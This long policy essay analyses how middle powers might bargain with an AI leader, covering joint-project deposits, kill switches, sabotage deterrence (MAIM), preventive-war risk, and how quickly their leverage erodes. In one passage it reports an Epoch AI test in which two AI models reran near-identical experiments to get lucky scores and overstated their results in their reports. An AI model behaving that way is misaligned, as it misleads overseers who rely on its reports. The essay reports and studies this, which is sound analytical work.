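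The countries could change these figures by making deposits that they forfeit if they leave. A deposit of 3 would cut the reward for leaving first from 12 to 9, so a country that trusted the other two would hold firm. But if it suspected that one of them was about to leave, it would still do better to take a deal (4 − 3 = 1) than to stay and lose 3. The deposit would have to exceed 7 to make staying the better choice. The group could instead combine the deposit of 3 with a fund that pays 5 to any member that suffers retaliation. Holding firm after a split would then be worth 2, and leaving would be worth 1.

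Leicht proposes something close to this for a joint AI project, in which members would pay most of their contribution at the start and lose it if they left. Brookings proposes making access to shared computing power and public contracts depend on continued contributions, and requiring a supermajority for major decisions so that one member could not hold up the rest. None of these rules would stop the United States from raising its offer. A country worried about invasion might accept almost any financial penalty in exchange for a firmer American promise to defend it.

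Leicht doubts that Britain, Japan or South Korea would join while they are on good terms with Washington. He would start with the EU, Canada and Australia, a group that includes ASML and its European suppliers but leaves out most of the rest of the chip supply chain.

Governments would also have to control their own companies. During the dispute over immersion machines, the volume of ASML's sales to China surprised the Dutch government, and when American officials complained, ASML's chief executive blamed the Dutch government, according to one of those officials. Even after a coalition agreed on an embargo, its companies could lobby against it or rush to fill existing orders.

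### Rival plans for the middle powers

Of the plans discussed here, only Davidson's seeks control over the leader's own systems, through kill switches and AI that refuses to crush other countries. His best reply to those who find the Chinese option unthinkable is that if Washington refuses a country with no other supplier, that country can only ask again. He also expects politics to change as more governments realise what is at stake. But he asks for the largest concession, and the countries with the best chokepoints would find his threat especially hard to make.

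Leicht would rather make allies indispensable. He reasons that as AI makes intelligence cheap, things AI can't easily supply, such as factories, robots and industrial data, will become more valuable. Germany, Japan and South Korea are strong in these areas, and the United States would want their industry on its side against China. The plan is also useful if AI turns out to be less important than people expect, because better factories still make a country richer.

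In *‘Middle Power Leverage’ is a Trap for Europe's Industrial AI*, Caffarra (2026) calls this plan economically naive. She argues that the party with better alternatives gets most of the gains from a partnership, and that contracts rarely protect the weaker side once circumstances change. A manufacturer that runs its factory on one company's model and cloud service would have no realistic alternative and would have exposed its processes and trade secrets. She says European businesses made this mistake before, when they built on American search engines and app stores and trusted the owners to treat them fairly.

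Leicht's best answer is that refusing to integrate could be worse. If allies close their markets or spend their money on weak models of their own, the United States will have little reason to supply them with good ones. Caffarra replies that downloadable models have narrowed the gap with the best American models, and that Europe should ask who will own the data centres it needs.

Davidson thinks wide use of AI protects a country because it makes it more expensive for AI companies to cut the country off, while Caffarra thinks it traps the country. Caffarra probably has the better argument while chips are scarce. An AI company that loses a European manufacturer as a customer can sell the computing power to someone else the same day, but the manufacturer may need months to rebuild its systems around another model. Europe could get some of the benefits of Leicht's plan without that risk if manufacturers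 kept control of their data and regularly tested a second model that could take over.

Brookings shares the worry about dependence but is less hostile to American suppliers. It wants middle powers to keep alternatives in selected layers of the technology, such as models, data and cloud services that customers can move between providers. It would concentrate on hospitals, power grids, railways and other places where control matters more than price. Unlike Davidson, it doesn't want countries to use their chokepoints to apply pressure, because that would invite the confrontation they are trying to avoid. Its strongest argument is that having an alternative protects a country without requiring it to threaten anyone.

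But the alternatives are still far from independent. Brookings' leading example is Noetra, a Japanese project to build AI models for robots and factories. It plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia chips, so it would remain exposed to American export rules. Brookings also estimates that its own plan needs several hundred billion dollars, while the most plausible European and national sources could provide only tens of billions.

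*The Moonshot*, by Leicht, estimates that a more radical option, a jointly owned company building frontier models outside the United States, would cost about $500 billion over four years. More than half of that would go on roughly three million advanced chips and the data centres to house them. The chips would be American, so the participating countries would threaten to withhold lithography machines and other supplies if Washington blocked the sale. Leicht thinks this might work, partly because many Americans would expect the project to fail and not bother to stop it. But he does not expect governments to find the money. If they did, they would control their own model but have no say over the American ones.

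In reply, *The Future's Not Set* (guywj) proposes that the same countries first pool their chokepoints to bargain for access to American models. If the United States bought off the members one by one, they would learn that their coalition could not hold before they had spent $500 billion on the joint project. If the coalition held, it could attempt the project later. Leicht could reasonably answer that an American government volatile enough to justify the project would not keep an access deal.

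Access is still easier to win than control, because the leader gets paid for access and gives up little. Guywj's coalition could make its first demand more durable by asking for deposited models and the chips to run them, instead of another contract for a service Washington can switch off.

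## Why a leader might agree, and how demands can backfire

A leader can sell access and keep all the control, so it needs a particular reason to share control. One reason is to secure supplies. A Dutch or Taiwanese government that expects Washington to discard it later may hold back capacity or keep its Chinese customers, and a lasting role in running the AI would make it a more willing partner. Partners can also provide electricity, sites and money, and make the leader's systems more acceptable abroad. Foreign governments might more readily use the leader's models in their power grids and armies if their own inspectors had seen the data centres.

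The leader could buy most of this with cash or discounts, though. Shared control offers more to a leader that fears the race itself. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that an American race to superintelligence would be self-defeating even if, as its supporters assume, superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. Rivals would then have reason to attack the project before it finished. An AI that could defeat the Chinese army would also threaten its makers if they lost control of it, and whoever did control it might have enough power to end American democracy.

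Katzke and Futerman call the situation a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back if the other does too. Suppose mutual restraint is worth 10 to the United States, racing alone is worth 8, racing against China is worth 2, and holding back while China races is worth 0. The United States should then hold back if it thinks China is at least 50% likely to do the same, and inspections could raise its confidence to that level. But if American officials think racing alone is worth 12, they will race whatever they expect China to do. The argument therefore works only on leaders who believe even winning would be dangerous.

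### When sharing technology stops a race

Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, model a leader that shares technology to keep a rival out of the race. (The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries with civilian nuclear power and checks that they are not building bombs.)

Two states, a leader and a laggard, decide in each period whether to pay for AI research. Research sometimes produces a discovery and sometimes an accident that harms both states. Each discovery is useful, and more valuable to a state that has it alone. Any new discovery by the leader might also be the transformative one, which ends the race and brings permanent gains to the winner and permanent losses to the other state. Nobody knows beforehand how many discoveries it will take to reach the transformative one.

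Under the deal, the laggard does no research. Whenever the leader discovers something, it hands over one older discovery, so the gap between them stays the same. If either side cheats, both stop cooperating permanently. While the deal holds, the leader is certain to win, the laggard gets tested technology without having to develop it, and both suffer fewer accidents.

A laggard that is far enough behind gives up even without a deal if ordinary discoveries are worth little. If they are worth more, it keeps researching however far behind it is, because the discoveries alone justify the effort. In one of Stafford and Trager's examples of this kind, both sides accept the deal only when the gap between them is one particular size.

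| Discoveries the laggard is behind | Laggard | Leader | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prefers to race | Would share | Race |
| 2 | Accepts the deal | Shares | No race |
| 3 or more | Would accept the deal | Prefers not to share | Race |

Keeping one discovery to itself raises the leader's payoff by 0.45 in every later period, while the laggard's accidents would lower it by only 0.25 a period on average. A leader with a safe lead would therefore rather keep the discovery and let the laggard race. It shares only when the laggard might overtake it, because its payoff is 5 lower per period if it loses the race than if it wins. If that difference falls to 2, the leader won't share however small its lead is.

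Stafford and Trager also explain why cash may not work. If the leader pays the laggard to stop, the gap grows with each discovery, until the laggard is too far behind to race and the leader can stop paying. The laggard foresees this and races at once. Sharing technology keeps the gap constant, so the laggard can still threaten to race if the leader stops sharing. Sharing can work even when one side cannot observe whether the other is complying, but only for some values of the costs and probabilities.

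Their example is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. In 1958, US intelligence estimated that several of the countries that later objected to the first American-Soviet draft could build a bomb within a decade. These countries held out for civilian nuclear technology, and Washington and Moscow revised the draft to promise it. The UN approved the revised treaty in June 1968.

But the model covers only part of what weaker parties in AI want. The game ends when the leader wins, so it leaves out what the leader does to the laggard afterwards, which is the strategists' main worry. In the model, the laggard gets technology but no say over the leader's systems. Its only leverage is its ability to race, which China has and the Netherlands does not. The Dutch can threaten to withhold chipmaking machines, but the model doesn't include suppliers. The laggard must also remain able to race. A country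 that had closed its laboratories and sold its chips would restart further behind than before, so it would need to keep its researchers and computers busy on work that the deal permits.

### The threat of sabotage

Rivals could instead threaten to wreck the leader's project. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, makes the best-known case for such threats. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, restate the argument and answer its critics.

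Hendrycks and his co-authors argue that a state with sole control of superintelligence could develop weapons that defeat its rivals' nuclear deterrents, and that no rival could trust it not to use them. The leader's project would depend on huge data centres, poorly guarded secrets and fragile supply chains, so capable rivals could disrupt it. They would probably start with cyberattacks that spoil training runs, and could escalate to destroying data centres. Fear of losing the project should discourage the leader from starting it. Hendrycks and his co-authors call this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. MAIM relies on the threat of an attack before a project succeeds, whereas nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of retaliation after a nuclear attack.

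Most middle powers could not carry out such attacks, but they could benefit if China or Russia threatened to. Hendrycks and Khoja think that states will not hurry to accept inspections without a strong reason, and that the danger of sabotage would give them one.

The threat works only if rivals can tell a bid for dominance from ordinary AI work. Arnold (2025), in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, doubts that they can. Spies can count chips and data centres, but an advance in algorithms may be invisible. The Chinese company DeepSeek's R1 model, for example, surprised senior American policymakers in January 2025. False alarms would also be common if real bids were rare. If a rival made a real bid in 5% of years, and intelligence agencies detected 90% of those bids but also raised the alarm in 10% of the other years, about two in three alarms would be false.

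Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without their strategy, and that the strategy includes inspections to improve visibility. Those points are fair, but the inspections do not exist yet, and a government that has publicly promised to attack is under more pressure to act on a doubtful alarm than one that has not.

Critics also ask what would trigger an attack. Wildeford points out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that AI progress has no event as unmistakable as a nuclear strike. Delaney adds in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that a leader could enlarge its training runs so gradually that no single step would seem worth a war. Hendrycks and Khoja propose a red line at fully autonomous AI research by a large fleet of AI systems. They answer the objection that such research could produce superintelligence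 within weeks by arguing that most projections range from months to years. They also argue that vague threats can work. The United States, for example, has never specified which cyberattacks would provoke a nuclear response, and nobody has used one to take down its power grid.

The most serious objection is that threats against a leader's AI project could escalate into war. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr argue in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025) that a state loses about as much by stopping its own project as by having a rival destroy it, so the threat of attack may not deter it from trying. In a later essay, *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr says that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. He thinks mutual threats would leave both sides ready to start a war over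 ambiguous evidence. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that small attacks would come first and leave time to negotiate. Even a leader that pressed on would have to spend heavily on protecting its data centres, which would slow it down and reveal its intentions.

Delaney roughly estimates a 70% chance that China will expect an American superintelligence to disempower it, a 60% chance that China will then sabotage American AI enough to delay it by at least six months, and a 60% chance that the United States will then back down. The chance of all three is about 25%, so a weaker party should not count on someone else's threats to restrain the leader.

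Mazarr would have both countries promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and then disperse and protect their data centres so that an attack would achieve little. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also relies on making AI infrastructure resilient. This would reduce the temptation to strike first, but it could also leave weaker parties with less leverage, because a leader that could withstand a Chinese attack could probably also withstand an ally's use of a kill switch.

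### How likely is a preventive war?

Katzke and Futerman think that a rational rival might risk a limited attack on data centres or chip factories if it expected superintelligence to destroy its nuclear deterrent. Burdette and Demelash are less worried. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2025), they apply research on preventive war to three scenarios and judge the probability of war to be low. They find that a war to preserve a monopoly on human-level AI is more likely than a war to prevent one. In the first case, the leader would attack to stop others from catching up. A weaker party would therefore be safer if it obtained its own copy of a leading model before anyone had a monopoly.

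Burdette reached a similar conclusion with three other colleagues at the American research institute RAND. RAND's summary lists six ways AI could lead to war, including accidents, bad advice from AI systems and leaders who start wars to distract from unrest at home. The researchers think none of these is likely to cause a major war directly, because leaders usually try to calm crises and nuclear weapons make aggression dangerous.

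Much of the disagreement is about whether AI could neutralise those weapons. In Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, James Fearon argues it could not. Nobody could rehearse a disarming strike under real conditions, and the defender could use decoys, move its weapons and disconnect its command systems from outside networks. Karl Mueller replies in effect that a government might attack anyway if it believed its deterrent was about to fail. Both may be right, so a government could start a war because it wrongly feared losing its deterrent.

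Arguing for shared control can also raise the risk of a preventive attack. *Import AI 430* (Clark, 2025) reports RAND's finding that such an attack is most likely when leaders expect AI to bring explosive growth and a lasting military advantage to whoever gets it first. Strategists want governments to adopt roughly these beliefs so that they will bargain now. A middle power can limit the risk by presenting its demands as insurance against an uncertain future, and by not telling rivals or allies that someone is months away from ruling the world.

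### How a demand can make things worse

A demand can leave the weaker party worse off even if it doesn't start a war. If the leader's obligations begin when it reaches a milestone, it has a reason to hide that it has reached it. Arnold expects a state that fears sabotage to spread false information that understates its progress, and Delaney mentions underground data centres and training spread over many sites. Stafford and Trager suggest that concealment costs the leader money, since it cannot sell products based on a hidden discovery. That is only partly true of AI, because a company can use an unreleased model for its own research.

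A possible remedy comes from one of their variants, in which the leader hands over technology on fixed dates, whether or not it has recently discovered anything. Weaker parties could similarly ask for quarterly inspections and a fixed share of computing power, instead of a veto that starts once AI reaches human level. They should also have inspectors in place before they demand anything that the leader could avoid by hiding its progress.

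A leader may also speed up if it thinks it can ignore the demand once it has won. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on a RAND exercise in which participants who saw an advantage in being first wanted a more aggressive American response. This reaction is most likely when the leader feels close to winning and the threatened penalty would take a long time to have an effect. If allies announce an embargo a year in advance, the leader has a year to stockpile chips. They would do better to agree on penalties privately and begin with a demand the leader can grant within weeks. An American leader would also be less inclined to speed up if China accepted similar limits, but middle powers can do little to arrange that.

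Japan's dispute with South Korea showed how a threatened customer starts looking for other suppliers. Suppose replacing a supplier would cost the leader $50 billion and an embargo would cost it $400 billion. If the leader sees a 5% chance of an embargo, its expected loss is $20 billion, so replacement isn't worthwhile. If a threat raises the chance to 20%, the expected loss becomes $80 billion, and the leader starts building a substitute even if the supplier never carries out the threat. Replacement becomes worthwhile once the chance exceeds 12.5%. A supplier can keep the leader's estimate below that level by guaranteeing long-term deliveries in exchange for a share in control, with the guarantee lapsing if the leader breaks the agreement.

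The risk that an ally uses a kill switch for blackmail, for example in a trade dispute, is greatest if it can act alone and using the switch costs it nothing. A moderate cost would help. Suppose that a broken AI agreement would cost an ally 50, and that the ally also wants a trade concession worth 10. If using the switch makes the ally forfeit a deposit of 20, it would still use it to avoid losing 50, but it would lose more than it gained by using it over the trade dispute. (A government might accept that loss once to look tough, so requiring a second country's agreement would still be wise.)

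A successful demand can encourage other countries to copy it. In Stafford and Trager's example, a laggard two discoveries behind gets technology but one three behind gets none, so a country that is three behind has a reason to invest until it is two behind. Imitation is most likely among rich countries or blocs that could afford a serious AI programme. The evidence from nuclear technology is mixed. Stafford and Trager cite studies in which countries that received civilian nuclear help were more likely to seek and acquire nuclear weapons, but one of those studies also found that joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty made a country less likely to start a weapons programme. After India's nuclear test in 1974, most major suppliers helped only countries that joined non-proliferation agreements. An AI leader could likewise offer benefits to every country that stays out of the race and accepts inspections,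 including countries that pose no threat to it.

Finally, a poor settlement can become permanent, as the two-tier Non-Proliferation Treaty did in 1995. The danger is greatest when weaker parties sign before they know what AI will be worth and later need the leader's consent to change the terms. They could ask for terms that improve automatically, such as requiring the share of the leader's computing power located abroad to rise from 10% to 30% as its total grows. They could also ask for chips and training for their engineers before they ask for votes, because having chips and trained engineers would strengthen their position in the next negotiation.

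### A coalition could abuse its power

A group of governments might not treat outsiders any better than a single leader would. Stafford and Trager point out that a technology deal can benefit its members and harm everyone else, for example by delaying useful discoveries. In Kreps and colleagues' collection, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies to enforce standards that distinguish military AI from civilian AI. They want to make arms control workable, but the cartel would appeal to companies partly because members avoid being shut out of lucrative markets, and it could use the same power to shut out a competitor from India or Brazil.

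The nine founders of Forethought's proposed project have less than a tenth of the world's population. Six of them could unlock the model and use it to dictate trade terms to everyone else or to help one another's governments suppress opponents. Katzke and Futerman's fear that superintelligence would overwhelm democratic checks at home applies to each of those governments as well as to the United States.

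Nine governments would still find it harder to agree on aggression than one government would to choose it, and any four could refuse to unlock the model. But this protects a country outside the coalition only if four members care enough about that country to refuse. Members could also trade favours. One might ignore another's border war in return for silence about its own repression. The founders could reduce the danger by giving non-members some of the key shares and requiring those non-members to agree before anyone used the model against another country. This would also slow the response to a real attack, so the founders might resist it. Countries outside the coalition therefore have the same reason to bargain early with the coalition as its members have to bargain early with the leader.

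## How long the leverage lasts

Advice to bargain early is of little use without some idea of when it will be too late. Three processes wear down a weaker party's leverage over an AI leader, and each works like a clock:

- The replacement clock measures how soon the leader can do without what others supply, by making it, buying it elsewhere or stockpiling it.
- The capability clock measures how soon the leader's AI gets so far ahead that the gap gives it a decisive strategic advantage.
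- The visibility clock measures how soon other countries can no longer see what the leader is doing, or can no longer respond in time.

Others lose their leverage when the leader no longer fears losing their cooperation. Any of the three clocks can cause this, so it may happen well before the leader has a decisive advantage. For example, if the United States could make its own lithography machines, it could ignore the Netherlands but would still have good reason to fear China.

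Slow-acting leverage expires sooner than other kinds. If the Dutch stopped delivering chipmaking machines, chip factories would keep using the ones they have. Suppose an embargo would take two years to slow the growth of the leader's data centres, and the leader expects a decisive advantage in five years. After three years it can stop worrying about an embargo, because the effects would arrive after it had won. A host country that can cut the power to a data centre in an hour would keep its leverage for almost the whole five years.

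### The last date to begin

Weaker parties need their leverage until the controls actually work. A leader that stops fearing its partners after signing can simply leave the job unfinished. The latest date to begin is therefore:

last starting date = closing date − time to negotiate − time to install

Suppose the weaker parties' leverage lasts five more years, negotiations take one year and the controls take three years to install. The weaker parties must then start negotiating within a year. If they wait two years, their leverage will run out with a third of the installation still to do.

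The answer changes a lot with the assumptions. This table keeps the year of negotiation and varies the rest:

| Window closes in | Last start if controls take 3 years | Last start if controls take 1 year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | A year ago | In 1 year |
| 5 years | In 1 year | In 3 years |
| 10 years | In 6 years | In 8 years |

One year is optimistic for a negotiation among many governments. Intelsat's members took about four years to bring in their permanent terms. At that pace, talks in the five-year example would have had to start at least two years ago. Even joint spending is slow. The EU took about 18 months to go from announcing its large AI data centres to inviting bids, and, as Brookings points out, the public money on offer shrank in the meantime.

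Some controls are also much slower to install than others. Ansari estimates that sealed chips to enforce an agreement would take five and a half to eight years to develop and spread. In the five-year example, they would arrive too late even if governments agreed on them tomorrow. Site visits, deposited models and data centres abroad could be in place much sooner.

Nobody knows how long the leverage will last, so a government has to plan for several possibilities. Suppose it sees a 25% chance that the leverage lasts three years, a 50% chance that it lasts five and a 25% chance that it lasts ten. A programme of controls that takes four years in total has a 75% chance of being ready in time if it starts today, but only a 25% chance if it starts in 18 months. A weaker programme that takes two years would be ready in all three cases if it started today, and would have a 75% chance after the same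 delay. A government that has already lost time should therefore probably ask for less elaborate controls.

### Replacing what others supply

Chips and the machines that make them seem to take the longest to replace. TSMC announced its first advanced plant in Arizona in May 2020 and began volume production there in late 2024. Lithography took much longer. ASML shipped its first EUV demonstration machines in 2006, but chipmakers did not use the technology in mass production until around 2019. A country trying to copy ASML today would benefit from knowing that the method works, but it would still have to recreate thousands of specialised parts and the firms that make them.

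American dependence on Taiwan therefore looks likely to last several more years. In October 2026, *Foreign Affairs* published an essay on the AI race by the historian Niall Ferguson, Lisa Klaassen and Eric Schmidt. The summary published with its Chinese translation, 虎嗅网's *谷歌前CEO与斯坦福学者联合撰文* (2026), describes TSMC as still irreplaceable. It also lists minerals and an ageing electricity grid among American weaknesses, which supports Leicht's view that countries with spare electricity have something to sell.

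The leader only has to get through a dispute, though, not replace a supplier completely. TSMC's Arizona plants need Dutch machines and Japanese materials, but Washington could keep the plants running for some time during a dispute with Taipei. A year's stockpile of chips would have a similar effect and take much less time to arrange than a factory. AI could also speed up the engineering. It might find a simpler way to make the light for an EUV machine, although people would still have to build the factory and get it working.

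Diplomatic support could lose its value without anyone building anything. The plan in Forethought's newsletter relies on the United States needing its allies to beat China. Washington would need their help less if China fell far behind or the two governments made a deal, and more if China caught up.

### The gap that outsiders can measure

The best public evidence of how soon the leader could gain a decisive capability advantage comes from open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. If other countries can run a model nearly as capable as the leader's best, the leader does not have that advantage yet.

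*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open model's lag as the number of days since a publicly available closed model first scored as well on a common index. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The figures fluctuate because open models are released only occasionally. Kimi was 64 days behind when its weights were released on 4 November, and its lag grew by one day every day after that.

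The lag also depends on the skill. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the average lag was about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. In cybersecurity it was six to seven months in October 2026, and in a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built furniture it was about seven. Britain's AI Security Institute has measured a shrinking gap in cybersecurity in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, where recent open models matched closed ones from four to seven months earlier, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025.

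Other comparisons differ even more. Willison (2026) reports in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the model scored 55 in October on a second index from the company Raschka relies on, behind only Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. But a contributor to the online discussion *How far behind are open models* points out that on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-2, an earlier Kimi model from January 2026 did worse than Grok 4 from July 2025. Together, the results put the visible gap between two and ten months, with no clear trend.

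A single company's lead is smaller still. In October 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI shared first place on Epoch AI's capabilities index, and Google was closer to the top than at any time since February, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. A government bargaining with one American company can still turn to another. But all three answer to the US government, so a government bargaining with the United States can't play them against each other in the same way.

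A follower can stay the same number of months behind the leader while the gap in ability grows. If AI progress becomes ten times as fast, a follower that stays three months behind will be behind by as much progress as now takes two and a half years. Whether that gap is decisive depends partly on how quickly the leader can turn research into weapons, factories and other physical things, which the follower could see and try to match.

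All these figures also cover only public models. Raschka warns that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If a company's best internal system is four months ahead of its best released one, a visible lag of three months is really a lag of seven. If a company stopped releasing its best models, the visible gap would shrink, because open models would catch up with a public frontier that no longer moved.

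### How much research AI already does

A lead of a few months is much more dangerous if AI is about to take over AI research. The most direct evidence on this comes from METR, a research organisation that tests AI models. It spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic between August and October 2026, reviewing data on released and unreleased models and interviewing about 15 employees. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

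The estimate is uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks. It falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear right answers. In a separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

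Epoch AI got a less impressive result when it tested whether AI could do a research project alone. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each received 3,000 hours of time on AI chips to invent a better way to train a model. Epoch compared their results with a method that human researchers had recently published and that neither model had seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, after an adjustment for how much it slowed training. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both models reran nearly identical experiments to get lucky scores and overstated their results in their reports.

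Newer models had probably learned about the human method in training. GPT-6 Astra got the best score by partly rebuilding that method, but still fell short of the original. So these models struggled to carry out a research idea even when they did not have to come up with it. Owen and Bye nevertheless describe recent progress as exceptionally fast.

METR's doubling is compatible with AI that cannot yet invent and test a good method unaided. If AI does half of a research team's work in almost no time and people do the other half at their usual speed, the team works twice as fast. To work ten times as fast, it needs AI to do 90% of the work, and to work a hundred times as fast, it needs 99%. The same arithmetic means that progress could speed up abruptly once AI can do the last few tasks that still need people.

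An acceleration widens the lead only if rivals don't share it. Suppose the leader is three months ahead and doubles its pace, while its rival continues at the old one. After a year the leader will be 15 months ahead, measured in progress at the old pace. If the rival has tools that let it work at 1.8 times the old pace, the leader will be only about five and a half months ahead. Access to nearly the best models can therefore slow the capability clock by letting others speed up their own research. They would also need the chips to do that research, and the American lead in chips is much larger than three months.

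### What outsiders cannot see

METR's investigation also shows how much outside scrutiny depends on the leader's permission. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence METR had found most informative because Anthropic redacted it. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR was free to publish its main conclusions, but an outside government cannot check the reasoning behind them. Anthropic also volunteered for the examination, which another company could have refused.

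Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at released models could reasonably see one jump in ability and otherwise steady progress, and that the acceleration becomes clear only when Anthropic's internal models are included. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.) A government that relied on public benchmarks could thus miss the start of an intelligence explosion.

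Even full access may not be enough for long. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. AISI's *Technical primer*, from November 2026, says automated research could outpace efforts to measure new abilities, assess their risks and test safeguards. The leader's own managers may be unsure what their systems can do, especially if they rely on AI reports as misleading as the ones Epoch AI received.

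Faster progress also leaves less time to respond. In the earlier inspection example, the response came with three months to spare, but it would come three months too late if the leader's progress doubled in speed. So weaker parties could lose the ability to spot advances in time to respond, even while the leader still depends on foreign chips. They could delay this with fairly little effort by asking for regular reports on internal models and for permission to show the evidence to their own experts.

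### Carnegie's four futures

Winter-Levy and his two co-authors at the Carnegie Endowment sort possible futures by the speed of frontier progress and by what they call the frontier premium, the gap between the best systems and cheap or open alternatives. They use this matrix to recommend national strategies, but each combination of speed and premium also affects how long others keep their leverage over AI leaders.

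| | Small gap | Large gap |
|---|---|---|
| **Slow progress** | The window stays open for many years, and a cut-off does limited harm | The replacement clock sets the deadline, probably many years away |
| **Fast progress** | The visibility clock matters most, because good alternatives exist but conditions change quickly | The window is shortest, and any clock could close it |

Fast progress with a large gap is the Chokepoint World described earlier. In Carnegie's account, it comes about when huge amounts of computing power produce dramatic gains and the leading companies learn to protect their methods and stop distillation, in which a developer trains a weaker model on a stronger one's answers. The leader then has more to gain from restricting access, and its rivals have fewer ways to catch up. A weaker party needs controls it can install quickly, since the leader could outgrow it within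 a few years.

If progress is fast but the leader's advantage stays small, a country that loses access to the best model can run another that is nearly as good. Shared control of the leader's systems would then be worth less, because dangerous abilities would soon spread to many other developers. Weaker parties might do better to use their leverage to get rules that cover every developer and enough chips to run the alternatives.

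A large gap with slow progress gives everyone more time. The leader can do real harm by rationing its best systems, but it still needs its suppliers until it has built its own factories. Renewable agreements are more attractive here because suppliers keep their leverage for longer. The danger is complacency, because the leader also has more time to build those factories.

Countries have the least reason to rush if progress is slow and the gap is small. In *The Race Worth Winning*, Leicht and Ball (2026) argue that middle powers can compete, and even lead, in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies. That strategy suits this future best, because a company that raises its price or cuts off service will lose customers to a competitor.

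Judging by public models, progress in late 2026 looks fast and the gap looks small, but unreleased models may have already widened it. Carnegie's researchers note that faster progress and a wider gap can occur together, since a method that depends on enormous computing power might both speed up progress and favour the country with the most chips. A government that plans for a small gap could therefore find itself in the Chokepoint World without much warning.

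### What the published forecasts imply

Few people have published an estimate of when the window for using this leverage will close. Leicht gives the clearest one in High Variance, putting it at a low single-digit number of years. If that means two to four years, a four-year programme to negotiate and install controls must start now or is already too late. A window that short suits the quicker access deals he prefers. Brookings also says the window is open and that long development times make delay dangerous, but it gives no closing date.

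Forecasts of AI progress are more common, but they concern different events. Mowshowitz quotes the writer Benjamin Todd, who extended the trend in Anthropic's data and projected that Claude would lead the company's internal research by mid-2027 and might do nearly all of it by the end of that year. In *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, a call for research proposals, Astralis Foundation is more cautious. It expects AI that can automate AI research within a decade, with a serious possibility that it will come much sooner, and thinks an intelligence explosion could then fit centuries of progress into a few years.

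In *The AI Balance of Power*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, Segal says superintelligence could be three to five years away if models keep improving predictably with more data and computing power, though he adds that many researchers doubt this. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* (2026), based on an expert workshop in July 2025, also found disagreement about how far AI research could be automated.

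The window need not close on any of these dates. It could close before superintelligence arrives, for example if the leader stockpiled enough chips to finish without its suppliers. It could also stay open after AI research is fully automated, if experiments still needed huge numbers of new chips. Automation would then strengthen Taiwan's bargaining position for a while, because each extra chip would produce more research.

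Todd's date deserves some scepticism, since it extends one company's figures by a year and Epoch AI's test shows how much AI still can't do. But it is early enough that weaker parties can't safely plan on having ten years. Planning for their leverage to last about five years seems a reasonable compromise, with some quick controls in place in case it ends sooner.

### The case for waiting

All of this assumes that the leader's advantage will grow. There is a serious case that it may not, and if it doesn't, weaker parties may get better terms later.

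Their strongest military argument is that nuclear weapons could make a decisive advantage impossible. A leader that risks losing several cities can't get its way against everyone else. Delaney argues that disarming a nuclear state would be hard, even with early superintelligence. The state's command systems can run without links to outside networks, which would block a cyberattack. Swarms of tiny drones might jam the doors of missile silos, but they would probably miss some, and dozens of warheads could survive. Fearon reached the same conclusion.

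A second argument is that a country's power also depends on things other than AI. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks how a slightly better model would lead to military domination. Factories, energy, minerals, engineers, alliances and logistics also help win wars, and he thinks people who warn of an AI victory tend to leave them out. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* describes both the United States and China as internally divided over whether the race must end in a military contest.

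Leads in technology also tend to erode. The American nuclear monopoly lasted four years, and open-weight models now catch up with public closed ones in months. Delaney points out that getting superintelligence a week before another country would not be enough to defeat it. If progress is fairly slow, or if China can steal model weights far into an intelligence explosion, the lead may never become large enough. AISI also sees reasons why automated research could slow down, which might shrink the leader's advantage as others reach the same obstacles.

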